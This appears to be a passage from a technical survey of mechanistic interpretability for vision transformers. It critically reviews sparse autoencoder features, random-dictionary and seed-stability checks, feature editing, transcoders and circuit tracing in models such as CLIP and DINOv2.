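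Gao and colleagues scaled the method up to 16 million features on GPT-4. Their results show that the percentage of a model's performance an autoencoder "recovers" can be misleading. When they replaced GPT-4's hidden states with reconstructions, the model kept 98.2% of its advantage over a version with those states set to zero, but its prediction error matched that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. The percentage is high because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

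### Choices for a ViT

**Layer.** Gao and colleagues picked a layer three quarters of the way through GPT-2 and five sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to contain abstract features but before the model specialises in predicting the next word. Many ViT studies also concentrated on late layers, but Joseph and colleagues released autoencoders for every layer of a CLIP and a DINO model with Prisma. In a ViT that reads its output from [CLS], patch states after the last block are a bad choice because they can't affect the prediction.

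[CLS] and patch tokens differ enough to need separate dictionaries. For CLIP, Prisma includes autoencoders trained on [CLS] only, on patches only and on all tokens. The number of live features rose with depth in the autoencoders trained on [CLS] and fell in those trained on patches. A single $k$ is therefore unlikely to suit all layers and both kinds of token.

There are also far fewer [CLS] states than patch states to train on. One pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images gives 1.28 million [CLS] states, but 63 million patch states in a model with 49 patches. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different numbers of hidden states from Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million states, reconstruction was already close to that of a reference trained on 500 million, but only 2% of the features closely matched the reference's.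 With 50 million states, 29% did. A [CLS] dictionary trained on one pass over ImageNet would see fewer than 5 million states, so a good reconstruction score would be little reason to trust its individual features.

Squared error gives outlier patches far too much influence. If 2% of patch tokens have ten times the usual length and the relative error is the same everywhere, those tokens account for about two thirds of the loss. Gao and colleagues scaled every state to length 1 before training, which removes the problem. Leaving out the outlier patches also works.

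**Size and sparsity.** Prisma expands 768 dimensions to 49,152 features, a factor of 64. For a single layer, the encoder and decoder together have 75 million weights, compared with 86 million in all of ViT-Base. There is no agreed rule for choosing the number of features or how sparse they should be. It is practical to try a range of values for both and keep an autoencoder that leaves no more than a fixed share of the variance unexplained, but the checks described later are reasons to prefer a much smaller dictionary than Prisma's.

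### Do images need more active features?

Joseph and colleagues found that their ReLU autoencoders for CLIP-B/32 used more than 500 features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 small at similar reconstruction quality. Their TopK versions with 64 or 128 active features still contained features that mixed unrelated things, so they suggested that images may need more active features. In a dictionary of 49,152 features, 64 is only 0.13% of the total and 500 is only about 1%.

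The share of dictionary features that are active is a misleading measure here, because a patch state has only 768 entries and 500 active features hardly compress it. Gao and colleagues tried 512 active features on GPT-2 small, which has the same width. Their measures of feature quality had mostly improved with more active features, but they got worse at 512, and many features were active nearly all the time. A ViT autoencoder with 500 active features per patch may have the same problems.

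Joseph and colleagues offered four explanations for the gap, and a later study allows a rough test of them. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained ReLU autoencoders with the same recipe and penalty on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, an image and text encoder similar to CLIP. The last column is for autoencoders whose decoder directions stayed random.

| Model and layer | Tokens per image | Features | Variance unexplained | Active per token | Active, random directions |
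|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Base, layer 6 | 257 | 6,144 | 10.5% | 552 | 1,177 |
| SigLIP-Base, layer 11 | 196 | 6,144 | 9.6% | 223 | 929 |
| DINOv2-Base, layer 11 | 257 | 3,072 | 4.5% | 76 | 389 |

Even if images are denser in information than text, that alone doesn't force the number of active features into the hundreds. Layer 11 of DINOv2 processes the same images as layer 6 and needs only 76 active features, about as many as GPT-2, with a better reconstruction. The dictionaries differ in size, which makes the comparison less reliable, though a smaller dictionary would normally reconstruct worse.

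Patch size could also explain the difference. CLIP-B/32 divides an image into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 handles up to 1,024, about 20 times as many, so each patch would have to carry more information. Dividing 500 features per patch by 20 gives 25, well within GPT-2's range. But this assumes that one image holds as much information as 1,024 tokens of text, and there is no particular reason to think so. Li's results are also evidence against this explanation, since DINOv2 used 552 features per token in layer 6 despite having five times as many tokens per image as CLIP-B/32.

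The special role of [CLS] can't explain the gap either, because the figure of 500 is for patches. It may explain a stranger number: in an autoencoder for Kandinsky's image encoder, 122,631 features are active on [CLS]. Dividing that by the encoder's 256 patches gives 479 per patch.

The remaining explanation is the use of training methods borrowed from language models, which the last column of the table gives some support. With the same penalty, autoencoders with unsuitable directions used two to five times as many features, so a high count can result from a poor dictionary. Prisma's finding holds for the models and settings it covers, but layer and training matter too much for it to be a general fact about images.

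Joseph and colleagues also found that inserting some reconstructions into CLIP lowered the model's loss, most clearly for TopK autoencoders on the [CLS] token in late layers. They suspect that the autoencoders remove noise. The autoencoders were trained only on ImageNet, so they may also have adapted CLIP to that dataset. Repeating the test on a very different dataset would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a lower loss means that the reconstruction has changed the model's behaviour, which is a defect in a tool meant to describe the original model.

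### A survey of 6,600 features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest survey of what these dictionaries contain. Kim and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2 at each layer, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Earlier vision studies had usually shown only the images that activate a feature most. Kim and colleagues also showed the most active patch and class, which made features much easier to interpret, especially in early layers, where a whole photo gives little hint of what a feature responds to.

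They first compared features with raw neurons. For each layer, they drew 640 pictures at random from both groups and rated each one as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which group it came from. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both sets of raters found features clearly more interpretable than neurons in every layer. The blinding and the outside raters make this better evidence than most in the field. But the features came from the residual stream, where there was little reason to expect single entries to be meaningful. It would have been a harder test to compare the features with MLP neurons, and more informative to compare them with random directions.

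Kim and colleagues then annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all. Early layers mostly had features for colours, lines and other local patterns. One responded to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fell inside a single patch. Later layers had more features for objects and their parts, such as one for the foreheads of various animals.

Two groups of features could be tested without relying on anyone's description of them. In the supervised ViT's second layer, Kim and colleagues found curve detectors like those in convolutional networks. They measured each detector's activation as the angle of a curve changed, and found that each responded most strongly to a particular angle and that together they covered the full circle. The second group tracked position. In early layers, these features were active on particular rows, columns or single patches, and together they covered the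 whole image. In deeper layers the patterns were more diffuse, which fits the earlier probing result that a token's position becomes harder to decode deeper in DINOv2.

Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some appeared to respond to the gap between two objects, or to vanishing points. They may have been hard to interpret partly because they were shown as highlighted patches, which are a poor way to show a relation between things elsewhere in the picture. The autoencoder may also have found worse directions in those layers.

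### Editing features in CLIP and DINO

A description based on top images says what a feature responds to, and an edit tests what it does. The simplest edit removes one feature from a hidden state and lets the rest of the model run:

$$x' = x - z_j\,d_j .$$

Subtracting a feature's contribution from the original hidden state preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, which would be lost if the reconstruction replaced the state. Adding a multiple of the feature's direction $d_j$ steers the model towards that feature.

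In *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues measured how strongly changes to sparse features alter CLIP's output and how wide a range of concepts they can reach. Stevens and colleagues (2025) edited vision features to test explanations of what they represent. If a feature represents stripes, removing it from a photo of a zebra should lower the zebra logit more than the horse logit. If the logits for all the animal classes fall by similar amounts, the label "stripes" was probably too narrow.

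How well steering works depends on whether success means only removing an object or also avoiding invented details. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove an object from CLIP's representation of 100 photos and had a language model describe the result. Using features trained on CLIP's global image token, they removed the object from 95 descriptions, but 84 of those also mentioned things that weren't in the photo. When they edited only the patches on the object, 53 descriptions still named it, 23 left it out but invented details, and 24 left it out without inventing anything.

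### Borrowing a language model's labels

Thousands of visual features take a lot of work to name, and the names are often ambiguous. Language models such as Gemma already have public dictionaries with labels, so Kravets and colleagues tried to reuse those for images. Their method, VISTA, works on a language model that accepts images. The image encoder and the language model stay frozen, and only the linear map between them is trained, with an extra loss term:

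$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{caption}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e^{\ell})-e^{\ell}\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $e^\ell$ is an image token's state at layer $\ell$ of the language model, $\mathrm{SAE}_\ell$ is an autoencoder trained on text, and $M$ is the set of layers where the term applies. The map therefore learns to produce image tokens that these autoencoders can reconstruct.

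To test the labels, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active features at each layer and asked a language model whether at least one label matched something in the image. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the extra term roughly tripled the match rate. The token that most activated a label lay inside the box around the named object in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA (another encoder trained without labels) and 20.1% for CLIP. The low CLIP figure matters for any per-patch analysis of that model, although it includes the effect of the learned map and was somewhat higher with larger language models.

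The steering results are less straightforward than the reported gains of 35% and 47% over methods that edit CLIP suggest. An edit scores 2 if it is clean, 1 if it includes invented details and 0 if it fails.

| Encoder and method | Removing an object | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, features trained on its global token | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| CLIP, features trained on its patches | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| CLIP with VISTA | 0.40 | 0.18 |
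| CLIP, same edits without the extra loss | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| DINOv2 with VISTA | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| DINOv2, same edits without the extra loss | 0.22 | 0.06 |

VISTA's gains come from comparing DINOv2 with CLIP. When both sides used CLIP as the encoder, VISTA did worse than the features trained on CLIP, and slightly worse than it did without the extra loss. With DINOv2, the extra loss made a very large difference, and that comparison is fair because only the loss changed.

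VISTA shows how a language model can be made to process an image token, but this doesn't establish what the ViT represents. Training moves the tokens towards labelled directions. A curve at 40 degrees or the left edge of the patch grid has no obvious counterpart in a dictionary learned from text, so the method is likely to miss the kind of feature that Kim and colleagues found in early layers.

### How well do random dictionaries do?

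In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. They put 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well and still miss most of the true features.

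They then trained deliberately handicapped autoencoders on language models. One kept its decoder directions at random values, drawn to match the overall spread of the hidden states. Another could move each direction only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with its random start. A third kept a random encoder, so that chance determined what each feature responds to. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
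|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In an automatic interpretability test where guessing scores 0.5, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the one with nearly random directions 0.88.

These autoencoders could still learn a good deal, so "nearly random" overstates their handicap. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point that training prefers, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The autoencoders with fully random directions are a cleaner control, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and at editing facts. Across all models and designs, the trained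 autoencoders were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 of concept detection and 20 of 30 of editing. Training does improve the features, but the usual scores rise only a little when it does, so a high score is weak evidence of a good dictionary.

For vision, Korznikov and colleagues compared Prisma's CLIP autoencoders with untrained ones, using pictures that activated rare features at several strengths. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearly more coherent, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Nobody rated these pictures blind, so the comparison mainly shows that the problem isn't confined to text. It also limits what can be concluded from Kim and colleagues' survey, which found sparse features easier to read than raw neurons. The survey's blind test didn't include a random dictionary, so nobody can tell how much of that advantage comes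 from learning the ViT's own directions.

### Checking features against known concepts

A test can be harder for a random dictionary to pass if it checks features against labels that don't come from the dictionary itself. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photos with labelled attributes, such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained autoencoders on one CLIP or DINOv2 embedding per image. For each attribute, they then looked for up to three features that together were active on the photos with that label, since a dictionary may split "striped belly" into separate features for stripes and bellies.

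A match of this kind can still come from a coincidence, such as striped birds being photographed on branches. Klotz and colleagues therefore had an image generator change one attribute at a time and checked whether the matched features followed. Their score is

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change in whether the matched features are active, for the attribute added and the attribute removed. Suppose 100 edits turn a solid belly into a striped one. If the "striped" features switch on in 50 images and off in 10, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.4. If the "solid" features switch off in 30 and on in 10, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.2, and the score is 0.6.

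For CLIP, this score fell almost to zero when an untrained autoencoder or random activations replaced the trained autoencoders, and the matching scores also dropped clearly. Three existing measures failed the same check on at least one dataset. The untrained autoencoder even scored higher than the trained ones on one of these, which compares neighbourhoods before and after encoding. The drops for CLIP are the best evidence so far that trained features in vision models track real visual properties. But an untrained autoencoder is a weaker baseline than Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained ones, which should go through the same test.

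The results also give a reason to avoid very large dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues tried sizes from 128 to 4,096. For TopK on the bird photos, matching kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. With more features, more matches occur by coincidence, and those matches don't hold after an edit. Prisma uses 49,152 features, far more than the largest size tested, and applies them to patch tokens instead of whole images, so the best size for that setting is unknown. Even the best dictionaries for bird photos matched the attributes much less accurately than supervised linear probes, so a probe is still the better choice for detecting a known property.

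### Features that change with the seed

Two autoencoders trained on the same hidden states from different random starts learn different features. If a feature belongs to the ViT, it ought to turn up again. Li tested this by effect as well as by direction. For each feature, Li found the one in a second autoencoder whose direction matched best, removed each of the two in turn, and compared the resulting changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the encoder's final tokens:

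$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction but half as large would just pass.

| Model and layer | Features | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Base, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP-Base, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
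| DINOv2-Base, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, so this test distinguishes learned features from random ones far more clearly than interpretability scores do. Li developed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary of 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Halving the dictionary raised the share to 70%, which agrees with Klotz and colleagues' preference for moderate sizes.

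The low figure for layer 6 may have the same cause as the unreadable middle layers in Kim and colleagues' survey. But Li's autoencoders at that layer also had 552 active features per token, and a sparser one might have been more stable. All the autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 images, so more data might raise every figure in the table, as it did for Ghosh and colleagues.

Two features with similar directions in both encoder and decoder can still fail the test, because they can add the same vector to different patches. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 such pairs failed. Comparing what the two features in a pair add to each token at the edited layer predicted the outcome with 23 to 34 errors in 2,560 pairs, and it doesn't require running the later layers.

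This instability may be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues cite work according to which unstable features lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. Two dictionaries might then cover the same properties of wheels but divide them up differently. Li's results give this only limited support in vision. Fitting a weighted sum of all the second autoencoder's features to the original feature raised the number of passing pairs in layer 6 only from 304 to 345. If the dictionaries differed only in how they divided up the same properties, the fit should have raised the number more, although a fixed sum can't always recombine features that switch on and off separately.

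Unstable dictionaries are especially a problem for studies that compare models. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features of the [CLS] token across layers and training epochs. Switching to a new autoencoder between these comparisons could make it look as if the ViT had changed. They therefore tried both one fixed autoencoder throughout and a separate one for each layer and epoch, and used whichever gave the higher correlation. They found that features moved between layers mostly early in training and that deep layers settled first. Taking the best match among many features inflates the correlations, but chance matches alone wouldn't obviously make deep layers appear to settle first.

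### Which claims survive

A feature from a ViT is a reasonable hypothesis about a direction in its hidden states. The evidence doesn't support treating the dictionary as a list of the concepts a ViT uses, since retraining the autoencoder with a new seed can replace most of its features. Claims about single features can have much stronger support. Kim and colleagues' evidence for curve detectors in a ViT's second layer is the features' measured responses to angles, which would hold even if another autoencoder never found the same features. Their position detectors still need to be compared with random directions, which might also favour certain rows because position vectors are part of the residual stream.

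A new study can apply the most useful checks at modest cost:

1. Report the number of active features next to the width of the hidden state, not only as a share of the dictionary.
2. Train a copy with frozen random directions and put its features into the same blind ratings. On Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each autoencoder, with 500 million states. A pass over ImageNet's patches in a model like CLIP-B/32 yields an eighth as many.
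3. Train a second seed, and build conclusions only on features whose removal has the same effect in both.
4. Before naming a feature, change the supposed property in a few dozen images and see whether the activation follows. Include edits that change something else nearby, since a feature for striped bellies that also responds to striped backgrounds has the wrong name.

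## Tracing computation with sparse replacement models

A dictionary of features can show that a ViT has one feature for green surfaces in layer 3 and another for Granny Smith apples in layer 9, but not whether the first helps to produce the second. The main obstacle is the MLPs between them. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), a sparse feature is usually a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A circuit that passes through an MLP therefore tends to be too large to interpret.

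### Transcoders

Their solution was to train a sparse network, called a transcoder, to do the MLP's job:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\tilde x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal L = \lVert \hat m - \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde x)\rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}.$$

A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP in the model. A sparse autoencoder has almost the same formula, but it is trained to reproduce its own input.

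Each feature $s$ then has an encoder vector $e_s$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d_s$, which it adds to the residual stream. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, it raises the input of a later feature $t$ on the same token by

$$a_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t),$$

provided LayerNorm's scale stays constant. With $d_s=(0.6,0.8)$, $e_t=(1,0.5)$ and $a_s=3$, the contribution is 3. The dot product doesn't depend on the image, so the same link exists on every input.

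*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* uses this formula to link transcoder features in ViTs. The formula is exact as long as the later feature stays among the 1,024 largest activations, which the transcoders keep for each token. A ViT-Base hidden state has fewer than 1,024 entries, so keeping this many features active raises the same doubts about sparsity as the dense autoencoders for CLIP did.

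Evidence is mixed on whether transcoder features are better units of analysis than neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined six transcoders for Gemma 3 language models and found that many of their features were essentially single neurons. In late layers, the transcoders also matched the MLP's response to small input changes less closely than a sparse set of the MLP's own neurons did, with cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 lower. Anthropic's experiments, described next, favoured transcoders on reconstruction and interpretability. Neurons require no extra training, so a ViT study should include them as a baseline.

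### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

When every layer has its own transcoder, the same concept often appears as a chain of near-identical features, each activating the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, shortened these chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

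$$\hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, z^{k}.$$

In an 18-layer language model, this reduced the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. With all the MLPs replaced, the model's most likely next word matched the original's in about half of the test cases. The test cases were chosen to be hard, and in each one the original model predicted the right word with a probability below 80%.

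A stand-in that disagrees half the time can't explain individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues built a corrected version for each prompt. They held three things fixed:

1. Every attention weight keeps its value from the original model's run.
2. Every LayerNorm keeps the denominator from that run.
3. At every layer and token, a constant error term supplies whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

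The only nonlinearities left are the features' own thresholds, and the output equals the original model's exactly. Each active feature on each token becomes a node in an attribution graph. The edge from $s$ to $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t},$$

where $h_t$ is the input of feature $t$ before its threshold. The factor $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the paths from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, so an edge can run between tokens.

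For example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letters, and from those features to one that promotes "DAG". Such graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning typically removed 90% of the nodes and lost about 20% of the explained behaviour.

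### What happens with 197 tokens

Suppose every token has 100 active features per layer, slightly under the limit of 128 in the CLIP transcoders described below. In a causal language model, a 12-token prompt has 78 pairs in which a token can influence itself or a later one, which gives 780,000 possible edges between two adjacent layers. In ViT-B/16, all 197 tokens can influence one another, which gives 38,809 pairs and 388 million possible edges. Pruning nine tenths of the nodes would still leave almost 2,000 in every layer, and many would be the same feature on neighbouring patches.

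*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by tracing only the language model inside Gemma 3. Gemma 3 pools its image encoder's 4,096 patch tokens into 256 before passing them to the language model. Experts still had to group the features by hand. Because the encoder was not traced, they also needed attention rollout to guess which part of the image each pooled token represented. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends transcoder graphs to transformers that generate images, where the analyst also has to follow many denoising steps.

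Two studies have tried to simplify the problem for ViTs themselves. One merges the tokens and the other mostly compares whole layers.

### Merging the tokens

Kim and colleagues used the sparse autoencoders from their feature survey instead of transcoders. Their residual replacement model describes each layer's residual stream by its features and draws edges only between adjacent layers. Each feature has one node for the whole image, whose activation is the average over all tokens. The importance of an edge from feature $u$ to feature $d$ is a sum over every pair of tokens:

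$$I(u\to d) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial m}{\partial d_j}\,\frac{\partial d_j}{\partial u_i}\,(u_i-u_i').$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the target class minus the average logit of all classes, and $u'$ is the feature's median activation. This is attribution patching, restricted to the effect that passes through $d$. Computing the sum directly, without computing each pair, made the method about 200 times faster, so it takes a few seconds per image.

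To find a circuit, Kim and colleagues' method first picks the $k$ features in the last layer that matter most to the class. It then picks the $k$ features in the layer before with the strongest edges to those already chosen, and repeats this step back to the first layer. Suppose feature A has a single edge of strength 3, to a chosen feature, while feature B has an edge of strength 1 to a chosen feature and edges totalling 5 to discarded ones. The method picks A, which does more to explain the features already in the circuit, whereas ranking by total effect would pick B.

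The other improvement addresses noise in the gradients, which arises in ViTs because of how attention and LayerNorm respond to small changes. Kim and colleagues adapted LibraGrad, which removes or rescales some of the backward paths. The features' contributions and a bias term then add up to the model's output. The researchers left out the bias term, which reflects interactions between features.

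They measured faithfulness on 1,500 ImageNet images by keeping the circuit's activations, setting every other feature to its median value, and calculating the share of the class score that remained. They also measured how much of the score disappeared when they removed the circuit, and reported this as "1 − completeness".

| Circuit | Faithfulness: ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP | 1 − completeness: ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
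|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 78.1% | 90.1% | 84.4% |
| Features, ordinary selection and gradients | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% | 94.2% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Features, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

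The faithfulness results are strong, and most of the gain over the ordinary method came from correcting the gradients. The completeness figures are much less impressive than they look, because random feature circuits already score 78% to 90%. Both measures average over circuit sizes from no features to the whole dictionary, and removing any half of a layer's features probably ruins the prediction.

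Because of the averaging, 94.1% also doesn't describe the circuits small enough for people to read. Those have three features per layer, out of more than 3,000 in at least one layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out a similar gap in language research, where the circuits that one study interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. A paper that shows a small circuit should report that circuit's faithfulness.

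### Apples, curves and graffiti

In the three-feature circuit for a photo of a Granny Smith apple, layers 0 to 5 mostly contain features for green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and for round fruit by layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9.

Much of this graph shows features being carried forward rather than new ones being computed. For all but three pairs of adjacent layers, the strongest edge joined the two features with the most similar directions. A residual stream should produce this pattern even if the block between the layers leaves the feature unchanged. A transcoder graph better separates carried features from computed ones, since its features represent only what the MLPs add.

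The circuits for curves are more informative. Kim and colleagues traced a layer 3 detector for the upper half of a curve by replacing the class logit with the detector's activation. Colour contrasts in layer 0 led to lines in layer 1 and simpler curves in layer 2. Researchers had already found the same sequence in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, so this is good evidence that a ViT can detect curves in much the same way.

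The method can also be used to find and switch off features that respond to misleading cues. ImageNet photos of freight cars often include graffiti, and the circuit for one such photo had a graffiti feature leading directly to the class. Kim and colleagues looked for similar features in seven classes, such as eucalyptus for "koala" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", and switched off one feature per class. They then tested how well the class score separated real examples from images that contained only the misleading cue.

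| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Separation (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix, which analyses the class's whole training set | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Removing a feature found in a single image therefore helped on other images too, with almost no loss of accuracy. But earlier work had already found misleading cues in these classes, and a person chose which feature to remove. An analyst might have found the graffiti feature just as easily by ranking layer 9 features by their effect on the logit. Comparing the two methods would show whether tracing the circuit was necessary.

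### A cross-layer transcoder for CLIP

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, kept the tokens separate. They trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, with three sparsity methods and three image datasets. Each layer had 12,288 features, 16 times the number of entries in the hidden state. With a decoder for every pair of source and target layers, each transcoder has about 850 million weights, roughly ten times as many as the ViT.

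On average across layers, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the real MLP outputs and explained 85% to 95% of their variance. In ViT-B/32, reconstruction was nearly perfect in the first and last layers and worst in layers 7 to 9.

Good reconstruction of each layer doesn't guarantee a working model, because training always used correct inputs. Once several MLPs are replaced, each transcoder layer receives the errors of those before it. These are the accuracies for the version that keeps the 128 largest positive activations:

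| Model and dataset | Original | [CLS] only, all 12 blocks | Patches, last 5 blocks | Patches, last 9 | Patches, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.9% | 80.2% | 75.3% | 68.7% |
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 54.2% | 51.1% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-100 | 84.3% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 65.9% | 65.5% | 60.8% | 58.6% |

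The replacement model works for [CLS] and for late patch computations, but errors in the early patch layers build up. This makes it less useful for studying how a ViT gets from pixels to objects, because that computation happens in the patches.

The [CLS] result also comes from an easy test, because the patches, which do most of the visual processing, still use the original MLPs. Gandelsman and colleagues also showed that CLIP's accuracy depends little on the direct contributions of its MLPs. Replacing the MLP outputs at [CLS] with their averages would show how much of the success requires a transcoder.

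A replacement model can match the original model's accuracy and still change many of its predictions. On CIFAR-100, replacing all the [CLS] computations in ViT-B/32 changed accuracy by 0.07 points but altered 10.4% of the predictions. Replacing the last five blocks for patches altered 15.0%, again with almost no change in accuracy. If the replacement model classifies a different set of images correctly, it is a poor guide to why the original misclassified a particular photo.

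Cross-layer transcoders showed no clear advantage over ordinary ones here. With all tokens and all blocks replaced in ViT-B/32, ordinary transcoders scored slightly higher on ImageNet-100 (70.1% against 68.9%). In Anthropic's language models, cross-layer transcoders had done better.

### Which layers get the credit

Chatzoudis and colleagues preferred the cross-layer version because it splits each reconstructed MLP output into one term per source layer. If $c_{i\to j}=z_iW_{\text{dec}}^{i\to j}$ is what layer $i$ contributes to the output of layer $j$, its score is

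$$\frac{c_{i\to j}\cdot \hat m_j}{\lVert \hat m_j\rVert^2},$$

averaged over tokens and images. The scores for one target layer add up to 1. For patch tokens, most of the credit went to the target layer itself. For [CLS], it was spread over many earlier layers, which they interpreted as [CLS] gathering information throughout the network.

A less interesting explanation for at least part of this is that the reconstruction formula has no bias term, so the features also have to produce the part of the MLP's output that is the same for every image. Early [CLS] features are well suited to this because [CLS] starts out identical in every image and changes little in the first half of a ViT. Subtracting the average output before computing the scores would separate this constant part from information about the image.

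To test the scores, they ranked the twelve source layers for each image and rebuilt the last MLP's output from only some of them. These are the results for ViT-B/32 with changes to [CLS] only:

| Output of the last MLP | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.65% | 43.12% | 80.42% |
| All 12 source layers | 61.31% | 43.26% | 80.54% |
| Without the highest-scoring layer | 59.91% | 42.78% | 74.86% |
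| Only the four highest-scoring layers | 60.72% | 43.00% | 80.48% |

On ImageNet-100, four layers were enough, and removing the top one hurt performance substantially. On CIFAR-100, keeping four was not much better than removing one, and the results were even closer when the changes covered all tokens (59.96% and 59.68%, respectively). The experiment changes only the last MLP's output and leaves all the attention layers and the other eleven MLPs running as usual, so it doesn't show that CLIP can work with four of its twelve layers. Keeping four random source layers, or replacing the last MLP's output with its average, would show how demanding the test is.

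### What the simplifications leave out

Kim and colleagues' average discards where things are in the image, so a green feature has the same node whether the green is on the apple or on the grass behind it. Opposite effects can also cancel. If grey patches on an elephant raise the logit by 2 and grey patches of sky lower it by 2, the edge has a weight of zero. The average also mixes [CLS] with the patches, so the circuit can't show when information moves between them, although activation patching suggests that this transfer is central to how a ViT reaches its answer. A compromise would be to give each feature one node for [CLS], one for patches on the object and one for the background. The graph would then have three times as many nodes, compared with 197 times as many if each token had its own.

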